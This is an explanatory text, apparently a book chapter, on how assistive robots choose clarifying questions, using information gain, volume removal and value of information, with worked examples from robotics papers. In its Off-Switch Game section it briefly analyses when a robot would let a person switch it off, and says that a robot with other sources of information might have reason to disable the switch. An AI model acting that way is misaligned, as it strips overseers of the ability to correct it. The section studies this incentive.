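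A person with an unusual wish has to answer more questions. Suppose each answer is nine times as likely under the person's actual wish as under any other. If that wish starts with a probability of 0.1, one answer raises it to 0.5. If it starts at 0.01, two answers raise it only to 0.45, and a third is needed to bring it above 0.5. If the model left the wish off its list, the robot can't identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, however many it asks.

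For a robot that stays with one person, the builder can treat the model's prior as a small number of past observations. Suppose the prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the blue, red and glass cups count as five breakfasts, and over the next ten the person chooses the glass cup eight times and the blue one twice. The glass cup's probability is then (5 × 0.02 + 8) / 15, or 0.54, which makes it the most likely choice despite its low prior. If the prior had counted as 50 breakfasts, the glass cup's probability would be only 0.15, and the robot would still expect the person to want the blue one.

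## Calculating which question to ask first

Once a robot has a prior and an answer model, it can score a question before asking it. In 2012, *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, by Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, applied this idea to spoken commands. In its strategy, a robot that fails to understand a command asks a targeted question and uses the answer to work out what the original words meant.

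A robot that hears "put the cup on the tray" may be unsure which cup and which tray the person means. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for the blue cup and 0.2 and 0.1 for the other two, and two trays are equally likely. The robot is more uncertain about the cup, which has an entropy of 1.16 bits, than about the tray, which has 1 bit. But if it can ask only one yes-or-no question, and the person always answers correctly, it should ask about the tray. The robot gains 1 bit by asking "this tray?" but only 0.881 bits by asking "the blue cup?", because it already expects the answer to be yes.

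### Splitting the probability in half

The opening example calculated information gain from how each answer would change the belief about the cups. The same number can come from the answers instead. The entropy of the intention and the answer together is the same whichever of the two the robot learns first:

H(intention) + H(answer | intention) = H(answer) + H(intention | answer)

Here H(answer | intention) is the average entropy of the answer for someone who already knows the intention, and H(intention | answer) is the average entropy of the intention after the answer. Information gain is H(intention) − H(intention | answer), so rearranging gives:

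EIG(question) = H(answer) − H(answer | intention)

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what it will hear. The second measures how unpredictable the answer would be even if the robot knew what the person wanted. With reliable answers the second term is zero, because the intention determines the answer, and the gain is just the entropy of the predicted answer. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of a yes:

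EIG = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in bits | 1 | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.286 | 0.081 |

The values are the same if "yes" and "no" are swapped. A question with a 50% chance of a yes is best, but the curve is flat near the top, so a 40–60 split is almost as good. Asking about something the robot already considers nearly certain or very unlikely is much worse.

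The first question should split the probability as evenly as possible, even if it splits the list of options unevenly. If four goals have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a question that separates them into two pairs splits the probability 0.8 to 0.2 and gains 0.722 bits on average. Asking "Is it the first?" splits it 0.7 to 0.3 and gains 0.881 bits. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) calculates the probability of each answer from the number of options consistent with it. This method is correct when all the options are equally likely, but here it would choose the two-and-two split.

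The robot can gain more than one bit from a question with more than two possible answers. Asking "Which cup?" would give it the full 1.16 bits, if it can understand the reply. A yes-or-no question makes sense when open answers are hard to interpret or the person can only nod or press a button.

### Which question about the balls comes first

Woodward and Wood's robot, which had to find one of 24 ball-moving tasks, shows how much the prior matters. This example assumes that its teacher answers every question correctly. Under the uniform prior, "move this ball?" has a one-in-three chance of a yes. A yes leaves eight tasks, with an entropy of 3 bits, and a no leaves 16, with an entropy of 4 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 3.67 bits, down from 4.58, so the gain is 0.918 bits, as the formula predicts. "This distance?" has a one-in-four chance of a yes and gains 0.811 bits, so the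 robot should ask about the ball before the distance.

Now suppose the robot already gives ball 1 a 0.9 probability of being the one to move, perhaps because the teacher is looking at it, and gives each of the others 0.05. The robot still knows nothing about the distance, and considers the two remaining balls equally likely to be the reference.

| Question | Gain with a uniform prior | Gain with ball 1 at 0.9 |
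|---|---|---|
| "Move ball 1?" | 0.918 | 0.469 |
| "Is ball 2 the reference?" | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| "This distance?" | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| "One of the two shorter distances?" | 1 | 1 |

Asking whether ball 1 is the one to move now gains only 0.469 bits, so the robot should ask about the reference ball first, then the distance, then the ball to move. If ball 1 is almost certainly the one to move, the reference is almost certainly ball 2 or ball 3. Asking whether it is ball 2 is then about equally likely to get a yes or a no, so the question gains nearly one bit.

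The last question in the table is the best under both priors, but the real robot couldn't ask it. It could only light a ball, pick one up, put it down or slide it. To show a distance, it had to be holding a ball or have one already in position, and it could slide the ball only one step at a time. A teacher who saw the wrong ball at the right distance would also have had nothing clear to approve. In the trials, the robot typically became sure of the ball to move before the reference ball, and of the distance last. The prior favours starting with a ball, but the available movements would have encouraged the same order without it.

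The order doesn't always affect the total number of questions. If the robot must be certain of every detail, it needs an average of 1.67 questions for the ball to move, 1 for the reference and 2.25 for the distance, or 4.92 in all. Asking about the ball before the distance doesn't save any questions, because knowing one doesn't help the robot guess the other. If the robot could ask about two distances at once, the average would fall to 4.67, the lowest possible for 24 equally likely tasks.

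The order of questions matters when the robot may have to stop early. With ball 1 at 0.9, the robot's best guess at the whole task has a 0.1125 probability of being right. Asking one question about the distance doubles this to 0.225, while asking one about ball 1 raises it only to 0.119.

The questions in *Asking Smarter Questions* focus on neglected features because the gain from a question also depends on the prior there. Once the robot has told the person to concentrate on those features, a pair of movements that differ only in other features has a gain of zero.

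### Equal weights can reverse the ranking

Ghose and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating every answer as equally likely. With a strong prior, this shortcut can cause problems beyond inaccurate gains. Suppose answers are reliable and three dishes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.569 bits.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Correct gain | Gain with equal weights |
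|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it the first?" | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.069 |
| "Is it the second?" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.420 |

The correct calculation favours asking about the first dish. A no would leave the robot with two equally likely dishes, but this happens only 10% of the time. A robot that gives yes and no equal weight would count this risk as 50%, and would also count the chance of a yes about the second dish as 50%. It would then ask about the second dish, even though it should expect a no 95% of the time.

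The shortcut can even produce negative gains. If one dish has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, asking about the first gains 0.469 bits, but the shortcut gives −0.86. A negative gain would mean that the question makes the robot less certain on average, which is impossible.

The correction is easy because the right weights are the answers' probabilities, which the robot already has to calculate for the denominator of Bayes' rule.

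### Three rules for scoring a question

Information gain is one of several rules that robots use to choose which question to ask first. In the formulas below, a is an answer, and U is how good an action is for the person.

| Rule | Score of a question |
|---|---|
| Volume removal | 1 − Σ P(a)² |
| Information gain | H(answer) − H(answer \| intention) |
| Value of information | Σ P(a) × (best expected U after a) − (best expected U now) |

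*Volume removal* measures how much the total probability falls in the first half of Bayes' rule. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible set of reward weights by the chance of that answer under those weights. The total falls from 1 to P(a), so the answer removes 1 − P(a) of the volume before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again. The expected removal is therefore Σ P(a) × (1 − P(a)), which equals the formula in the table. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used a more cautious version, which scores a comparison of two movements by the smaller of the two volumes that its answers could remove. This score is also highest when both answers are equally likely.

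With reliable yes-or-no answers, volume removal equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This peaks at one half and ranks questions in the same order as information gain. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, treat the two rules as equivalent when there is no noise. The rankings differ when people find some questions harder than others.

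### Why volume removal can favour useless questions

A robot learns nothing by showing someone the same movement twice and asking which they prefer. The person picks each option half the time, whatever their reward weights, so the robot multiplies every probability by one half, rescales, and ends up with the belief it started with. Before rescaling, though, the answer has removed half the volume, which is the most that any question with two options can be expected to remove. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal, whereas information gain gives it zero, the lowest possible score.

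The delivery robot's question about saving time or avoiding grass has a milder form of the same problem. Its three samples gave the faster route probabilities of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23, which average 0.5. Volume removal therefore scores the question at 0.5, the same score it would give if the robot showed one route twice. The expected information gain is 0.15 bits for the question with two different routes and zero for the one with a repeated route.

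Nearly identical options are harder to filter out than identical ones. In the merging example from Bıyık and colleagues, the car could divide its range of 20 to 30 miles per hour in half by asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but a person couldn't feel the difference.

A simple answer model shows how uninformative this question is. Suppose the passenger loses one unit of reward for every mile per hour between the actual speed and their favourite, and β is 1. Someone whose favourite speed is 22 then chooses 24.9 over 25.1 only 55% of the time. The information gain is about 0.007 bits, so gaining one bit would take over a hundred such questions. Asking passengers to choose between 20 and 30 gains 0.76 bits, because nearly everyone has a clear preference. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

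This follows from the two terms of information gain. For either question, the robot considers both answers equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. But the passenger's uncertainty, H(answer | intention), averages 0.99 bits for the close speeds and 0.24 for the distant ones. The rule therefore favours questions that are hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to answer. It needs no separate penalty for difficult questions, provided the answer model accurately reflects which ones people find difficult.

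Another remedy is to let people say that the options are "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ for the smallest difference that people notice:

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r₂ − r₁))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(choose 1) × P(choose 2)

With δ = 1, the value they use, someone who sees two identical movements says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Allowing this third answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Identical options no longer get the highest possible volume-removal score, 0.67, but they still get 0.64. A comparison in which each person strongly prefers one option, and the robot has no idea which, gets only about 0.5.

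### Learning from people with each rule

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed replacing volume removal with information gain in this kind of learning, and Bıyık and colleagues developed and tested the idea further. They simulated people with random reward weights and noisy answers in four settings: an abstract mathematical system, a car on a motorway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm. They ran each experiment 100 times, with and without the "about equal" option.

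The robots using information gain learned the weights faster in every setting and in both versions. Robots using volume removal improved a great deal with the extra option but still learned more slowly. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions, especially early on. This probably explains part of the faster learning, though the two rules also differ in how much the robot learns from a correct answer.

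The researchers then tested real people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they compared two movements, one based on the weights learned under each rule, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

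These are good reasons to choose information gain over volume removal. The human evidence is somewhat narrower than the simulations, because participants first ranked the features to encourage consistent answers. People who hadn't thought about their priorities might have found both kinds of question harder. The study also skipped the final comparison for the Fetch arm, because finding the best movement would have taken too much computation.

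Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both rules use the same sampled weights and answer probabilities. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, a later paper on asking several questions at a time, adopts information gain because of these results.

### Learning the weights or finding a good movement

A robot can learn a lot about someone's preferences while showing them movements they dislike. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens late in learning. Information gain favours options that the robot expects to be about equally good, because it can't predict which one the person will choose. It also favours options that are very different from each other, because the person can choose between them easily. Once the robot has an accurate estimate of the person's preferences, the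 options that meet both conditions tend to have a reward near zero.

For example, suppose the delivery customer's true weights are 0.6 on saving time and 0.8 on avoiding grass, and the robot has almost learned them. One route scores 0.8 on time and −0.6 on grass, and another scores −0.8 and 0.6. Both have a reward of zero, so they make an informative comparison. A route that scores 0.6 and 0.8 has a reward of 1, but the customer may never see it during training, so the robot seems to them to have learned nothing.

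Dennler and colleagues combine information gain with a search method that gradually moves towards behaviour the person has ranked highly. The robot draws many candidate movements from its current search area, groups similar ones and shows the person the centre of each group. The options improve over time but stay different enough to compare. People used this method to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, and preferred it to the alternatives.

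Other rules also aim at good behaviour instead of accurate weights. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for comparing such methods, includes one that asks about sets of weights whose best movements would cause the most regret if the robot confused them. Another, Thompson sampling, draws weights at random from the belief and tries the movements that would be best under them. Both can find the best movement with fewer questions than information gain, although they may learn less about the person's weights. A further rule chooses two likely sets of weights that disagree strongly and shows the best movement for each, which avoids the nearly identical pairs that volume removal produces.

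### Scoring a question by the action that follows

*Value of information* measures how much an answer would improve what the robot does next. Lu and colleagues use it to choose their robot's single question. If all mistakes are equally bad and a success is worth R, acting immediately has an expected value of R times the probability of the likeliest target. The expected value of asking first is:

V(question) = −cost + Σ P(answer) × R × (highest probability after that answer)

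When yes-or-no answers are reliable, the robot acts on the most likely goal that fits the answer. Its chance of success is therefore the highest prior probability among the goals that would get a "yes" plus the highest among those that would get a "no." Any question that separates the two most likely goals maximizes this chance.

This can conflict with information gain. Suppose a carpenter wants one of seven tools. The probabilities are 0.26 for the steel hammer, 0.24 for the rubber mallet, and 0.10 each for the spanner, chisel, brush, pencil and roll of tape.

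| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information gain | Chance of success after one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something to hit with?" | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.36 |
| "The hammer?" | 0.26 | 0.827 bits | 0.50 |
| "Is it made of metal?" | 0.46 | 0.995 bits | 0.50 |

Asking "Something to hit with?" divides the probability in half. But after a yes, the robot must guess between the hammer and the mallet, and after a no, it must guess among five equally likely tools. If it has to fetch something after one answer, it will be right 36% of the time. Asking "The hammer?" gains less information but leads to the right tool 50% of the time, because a yes identifies the hammer and a no leaves the mallet as the most likely tool.

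The last question provides almost as much information as the first and the same chance of success as the second, because it puts the hammer and the mallet on different sides and divides the other tools between those sides. A builder can look for such questions by ranking candidates by value and breaking ties by information gain.

Different questions often improve the robot's chance of success equally. With a uniform prior over N goals, any reliable yes-or-no question raises that chance from 1/N to 2/N. If ten drinks are equally likely, asking whether the person wants a particular one gains 0.469 bits, and asking whether the drink is among a particular five gains 1 bit. A robot that can ask only one question has a 20% success rate with either.

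Lu and colleagues build their questions from a fixed list of attributes, such as colour, size, shape and position. A vision-language model labels which candidates have each attribute, and the robot considers every attribute that splits the candidates into two groups, except those the person has already mentioned. In the earlier mug example, the blue mug had a probability of 0.577, the glass 0.271 and the red mug 0.152. Asking "Is it the blue one?" would raise the chance of success from 0.577 to 0.848, compared with 0.729 for "Is it the red one?"

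Before choosing a question, the robot discards the least likely candidate objects, keeping the smallest set with at least 90% of the probability. This saves computation and avoids questions about very unlikely objects. But by the robot's estimate, there is up to a 10% chance that the target is among the discarded objects, and the value calculation leaves out that risk.

Value of information can also account for how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a robot is making a salad for a guest who is equally likely to want the dressing mixed in or on the side, and a wrong guess carries a loss of 1. There is also a 5% chance that the guest is allergic to nuts. Serving nuts to an allergic guest carries a loss of 100, and leaving them out for a guest who could have eaten them carries a loss of 1.

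The question about dressing gains 1 bit and the one about nuts only 0.286, but the question about nuts is worth almost twice as much. Without an answer about the dressing, the robot expects to lose 0.5. Without an answer about the allergy, it will leave the nuts out to be safe and expects to lose 0.95, because 95% of guests would have enjoyed them. The question's value comes from making the salad better for those guests, since the allergic guest would have been safe anyway.

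To use value of information, the builder has to assign a number to how bad each mistake would be. Information gain doesn't need these numbers, and it is a reasonable choice when the robot doesn't yet know how it will use what it learns. If the robot will act immediately, value of information is closer to what the person cares about.

### Answers that may be wrong

The second term of information gain accounts for mistaken answers. If people are wrong 10% of the time whatever the question, that term is 0.469 bits. In the ball task with a uniform prior, the gain for "move this ball?" falls from 0.918 to 0.479 and the gain for "this distance?" from 0.811 to 0.412. The ball question still ranks first, because errors that are equally common for every yes-or-no question don't change the ranking.

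The ranking can change when people answer some questions more reliably than others. Suppose teachers are wrong about balls 2% of the time but wrong about distances, which are hard to judge by eye, 20% of the time. "One of the two shorter distances?" still splits the probability in half, but its gain drops from 1 bit to 0.278 bits, while the gain from "Move this ball?" drops only to 0.78 bits. A robot that looked for an even split would still ask the distance question.

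Builders therefore need error rates for each kind of question, because an overall average could mislead them. They also need to know whether mistakes are independent, because repeating the question probably won't help if the person misunderstood what "this distance" refers to.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when answers are noisy, a chance of error can remain even after every available question has been asked. The builder then has to decide how much risk to accept, as Woodward and Wood did with their 98% threshold.

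### Looking beyond the next question

The best single question may be a poor first question when the robot can ask more than one. If the carpenter's robot can ask two questions, starting with "something to hit with?" leads to the right tool 70% of the time. After a yes, the second question separates the hammer from the mallet, and after a no it narrows down the other five. Starting with "is it made of metal?" also reaches 70%, but starting with "the hammer?" reaches only 60%, so the rule that was better for one question is worse for two.

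Ideally, a robot would plan for every possible conversation, choosing each later question based on the earlier answers. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large problem efficiently. Most robots therefore choose the best next question, update their beliefs based on the answer, and repeat.

Choosing questions one at a time often works well. Golovin and colleagues describe a guarantee that applies when answers are reliable and the robot has to identify the exact goal. If p is the prior probability of the least likely goal, the average number of questions is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible. For the 24 equally likely tasks, this limit is about 4.2 times the minimum. It rises to 7.9 times if the least likely goal has a probability of 0.001. A robot will usually do much better than the limit.

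The guarantee no longer holds when the robot needs only part of the answer. In a household version of an example from Golovin and colleagues, a person wants one of twenty equally likely dishes. The robot has the ingredients for nineteen of them and would have to shop for the twentieth. For now, it needs to know only whether to go to the shop. Suppose it can ask about one dish at a time and chooses questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty about which dish the person wants. Every possible first question gains 0.286 bits, so the robot has no reason to start with the twentieth dish. It might ask about ten dishes on average, when a single question about the twentieth would have been enough.

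Measuring uncertainty about the decision solves this case. Asking about the dish that needs shopping still gains 0.286 bits, while asking about any other dish gains only 0.004. But this measure can also fail, because some questions are useful only together. Suppose two people are each equally likely to want red or white wine, and the robot needs to know whether to open one bottle or two. It can work this out from both answers, but one person's choice gives no information about whether they want the same wine. Each question alone therefore has an information gain and a value of zero, so a robot that looks only one question ahead has no reason to ask either.

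Golovin and colleagues propose scoring a question by the pairs of possibilities it separates. The robot lists every pair whose members would lead to different decisions and weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities. In the wine example, there are four equally likely combinations and four such pairs, each with a weight of 1/16. Learning what the first person wants rules out at least one member of three of these pairs, so this question scores 3/16. That gives the robot a reason to ask it, and the second question separates the last pair.

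The method also handles some kinds of noise by treating each pattern of mistaken answers as a separate possibility that leads to the same decision. Its guarantee is weaker than for reliable answers, with 2 × ln(1/p) in place of ln(1/p), but it applies to problems for which information gain and value of information have no such guarantee. In an experiment that classified people by which economic theory best explained their choices, a faster approximation of the method typically did better than both.

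A more direct approach is to search several steps ahead. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* adds the expected gains of later questions to the gain of the current one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) includes a robot that searches four steps ahead for actions that will reveal a person's goal. Its score combines information gain with a reward for helping with the most likely goal, so the robot keeps working while it learns. The paper's own method looks for situations in which people with different goals would act most differently, regardless of the robot's current estimate of the goal. Ignoring that estimate protects the method from a bad prior, but the robot may spend time distinguishing goals that a good prior would already have made unlikely.

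The number of questions a robot has to score grows quickly as it plans further ahead. With ten candidate questions and two possible answers to each, a robot that plans two questions ahead has to score 200 possible second questions, and one that plans four ahead has to score 80,000 possible fourth questions. That may be manageable when scoring takes only simple arithmetic, but not when each score requires a call to a language model or a new robot movement.

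Some robots save time by preparing several questions at once. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions usually produces ten versions of the same one, and the first answer makes the others nearly useless. Bıyık and Sadigh start with the 200 highest-scoring comparisons instead. One of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar and removes the lower-scoring one, until ten remain. The person waits less but usually answers more questions, because the robot can't use the first nine answers to improve the tenth question.

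## Deciding whether to ask, act or stop

Even the highest-scoring question may not be worth asking, because the person has to stop and answer, the robot has to wait, and the answer may not change what the robot does. A robot considering an action can take it, do nothing, or ask first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice as a game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The same calculation gives the value of consulting someone about any risky action.

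### What consulting is worth

The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero, whoever does it.

Suppose a robot is about to throw away some old papers. This is worth +10 to the person if the papers are rubbish and −20 if they are not. If p is the probability that they are rubbish, acting immediately is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average. A person who knows which papers matter will let the robot go ahead only if these are rubbish, so asking first is worth 10p on average.

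| Probability of the good case | Act | Do nothing | Consult | Gain over the best unaided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The gain is the smaller of 10p, the benefit the robot would miss by doing nothing, and 20(1 − p), the harm it would risk by acting. It is largest when p is two thirds, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. Entropy is highest when p is one half, where the gain is only 5, so the robot does not need advice most when it is most uncertain about the papers.

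If consulting the human lowers utility, the robot should do it only when the expected gain is larger than that loss. With a loss of 1, it should consult when the probability of the good case is between 0.1 and 0.95, and with a loss of 3, when it is between 0.3 and 0.85. The prior sets the robot's starting probability. If the prior wrongly gives the good case a probability of 1, the robot has no more reason to ask than if it knew the good case was true.

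Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by consulting the person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof assumes that consulting has no downside, that the person always makes the right choice, and that this choice depends on what the action is worth to them. If lightning tripped the switch regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would never beat the better of acting immediately and stopping. The proof also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could find out more in some other way might have a reason to disable the switch, do so, and then decide for itself.

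Making a robot more uncertain isn't enough to make it both safe and useful. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less helpful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the person may be wrong

An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to know better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model less extreme cases with a noisily rational person, who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from consulting is:

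gain = σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(override) is the probability that the person reverses the robot's own choice. The second term is what the robot would lose if the same number of overrides happened at random. Consulting the person therefore helps most when the robot is uncertain and the person is discerning, and it can do harm when the robot is confident and the person is careless.

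Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve assumption and allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Their robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. If the person is right 90% of the time about the papers, consulting them at p = 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20, or 4.6, still much better than doing nothing. At p = 0.95, consulting them is worth 8.45 and acting immediately is worth 8.5, so the robot should act without asking, even with no penalty for asking.

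This small loss arises because the robot has to obey. If it treated the person's "no" as evidence instead, its belief in the good case would fall from 0.95 to 0.68, still just above the two thirds at which acting becomes worthwhile, and it would throw the papers away anyway. Receiving advice can't hurt a robot that is able to ignore it, but the robot has to obey an off switch for the switch to be useful.

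A person's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how useful it is to consult them. At p = 0.6, someone who agrees too readily might be right 99% of the time when the action is good but only 50% when it is bad, while someone overcautious might be right 50% of the time when it is good and 99% when it is bad. The overly agreeable person is right more often overall (79% against 70%), but consulting them is worth only 1.9, compared with 2.9 for the overcautious person, because wrongly allowing the action does twice as much harm as wrongly preventing it.

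### One question about two bottles

MIGU applies the same reasoning to a robot that can ask one yes-or-no question. In one trial by Lu and colleagues, a person asked for a bottle and pointed towards several. After combining the words with the gesture, the robot gave the two leading candidates probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. Together they pass the 90% that the robot keeps, so it drops the others and rescales these two to 0.568 and 0.432. If bringing the right bottle is worth R, the choice is between:

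- acting now, worth 0.568 × R
- asking a question that separates the two, worth R − cost

The robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.432 × R, where R is the reward for success. In the trial, it asked and then planned how to grasp the right bottle.

The robot can simplify this calculation by using only the probability of the second most likely candidate, because a reliable answer that separates the top two raises the chance of success by exactly that amount. If the most likely candidate has a probability of 0.55, such a question is worth up to 0.45 of the reward when there is one rival, but only 0.05 when there are nine equally likely ones.

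A stronger prior makes the runner-up less likely, so a question is worth less. If the robot also learned from separate records that this person wants the first bottle four times as often as the second, the probabilities would become 0.84 and 0.16, and a question would be worth at most 16% of the reward.

The discarded candidates had 5% of the original probability, so the question actually raises the chance of success from 0.54 to 0.95, a gain of 0.41. The 90% cut matters more when one candidate reaches it alone. The robot then has nothing left to ask about, so it acts even if a question would take almost no time or effort.

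This is risky if a mistake could do harm. Lu and colleagues score every failure as zero, so bringing bleach counts as no worse than bringing nothing. With a penalty L for the wrong bottle, the most reward the robot should give up to ask a question rises to the runner-up's probability times (R + L). If the wrong bottle does as much harm as the right one does good, the limit in this trial doubles to 0.86 × R. But a 9% chance of bleach would still not affect the robot's decision if it had already discarded that candidate.

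Lu and colleagues tested the system on a wheeled humanoid robot with eight tasks, each repeated three times. Planning succeeded in 22 of 24 runs (91.7%) when the robot could ask for clarification and 20 of 24 (83.3%) when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining words with gestures made a much larger difference, since planning succeeded in only 45.8% of runs with words alone and 41.7% with gestures alone. Improving the robot's belief about what a person wants can therefore help more than letting it ask a question, and it doesn't interrupt the person.

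### A cost that falls with time

A second question is more annoying if it comes straight after the first. BALI, the cooking system that Ghose and colleagues introduced in December 2025, includes this in the cost of interrupting. The cost jumps to a maximum after each question, then falls steadily to a minimum:

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × t / T, until t reaches T

C(t) = C_min, from then on

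Here t is the time since the last question and T is how long the cost takes to reach its minimum. The robot asks when

H > C(t) × log n

where H is the entropy of its belief over n plausible dishes. Since log n is the highest entropy that n dishes can have, the rule compares the cost with the robot's uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum. For example, suppose there are four dishes and the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over six turns.

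| Belief over the four dishes | Entropy in bits | Fraction of maximum | When the robot can ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 2.00 | 1.00 | Immediately |
| 0.70, and 0.10 for each of the others | 1.36 | 0.68 | After 3 turns |
| 0.90, and 0.033 for each of the others | 0.63 | 0.31 | After 6 turns |
| 0.97, and 0.01 for each of the others | 0.24 | 0.12 | Never |

A robot with a uniform prior asks immediately at any cost below 1, whether there are two possible dishes or twenty. This makes the rule sensitive to how many goals the language model lists. If two dishes are equally likely, the fraction is 1. If the model adds six more dishes with a probability of 0.01 each, the entropy rises from 1 to 1.42 bits, but the maximum rises from 1 to 3, so the fraction falls to 0.47. The robot would now wait five turns before asking, although it is still split evenly between the same two dishes.

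A more basic problem is that the rule tests the robot's total uncertainty. Ghose and colleagues say the robot asks only when the expected information gain outweighs the disruption of interrupting, but the robot applies the test before it has considered any particular question. If none of its questions could tell the dishes apart, a robot with high entropy would still interrupt and learn nothing about which dish is intended. A builder can fix this by having the robot find the best question first and compare its expected gain with the disruption, but the robot would then have to score questions at every turn, including the many turns when it doesn't ask.

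### What the questions added

Each simulated cook in BALI's main test was making one of 30 recipes, from pasta to parfaits, but the robot didn't have the recipe list. The cook gave two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", then took turns with the robot to fetch, pour, mix and cook. Ghose and colleagues ran 967 of these interactions, one for every pair of preferences that at least one recipe satisfied. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average.

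The table compares BALI with GOOD, the dialogue-based system from Ma and colleagues. Accuracy is the percentage of steps at which the right dish was the robot's first guess or one of its first three.

| System | First guess right | One of first three right | Robot's mistakes per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
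| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal. Without these questions, BALI's first guess was barely better than GOOD's, although BALI made far fewer mistakes. The right dish was almost always among BALI's first three guesses, so the questions mainly helped it choose between dishes it was already considering. The larger model probably accounts for some of the last improvement.

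Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 6–7% of the interaction, which is hard to reconcile with these results. If so, the first guess should have been right at more than 90% of the steps, so the two measures can't be based on the same guesses.

Questions didn't always help this much. When the robot had the list of 30 recipes, questions raised the accuracy of its first guess only from 62.5% to 64.0%. When it also had thousands of example action sequences for each recipe, questions raised that accuracy from 68.4% to 95.0% and eliminated the robot's mistakes, with 1.23 questions per meal. The examples probably made such a difference because an answer such as "in the bowl" is useful only if the robot can tell which recipes it fits.

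The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot arm with three people from their research group. One asked for "something healthy" and began collecting vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, learned it was the bowl, and helped make a salad, though the person marked one step as wrong. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each move, so on a short job, deciding whether to ask could delay the person more than answering the question would.

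### A budget of questions

A robot that helps in a home every day could ask questions that are each worthwhile and still exhaust its owner. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, therefore give the robot a daily budget. At each hourly step between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., it does the following:

1. It infers the person's broad intention from what it sees and what it remembers of earlier days.
2. It decides whether to ask about that intention.
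3. It infers what specific help the person needs.
4. It decides whether to ask about that.
5. It acts, and stores the result for later.

Each question uses up one unit of the budget. When the budget reaches zero, the robot has to act on its best guess.

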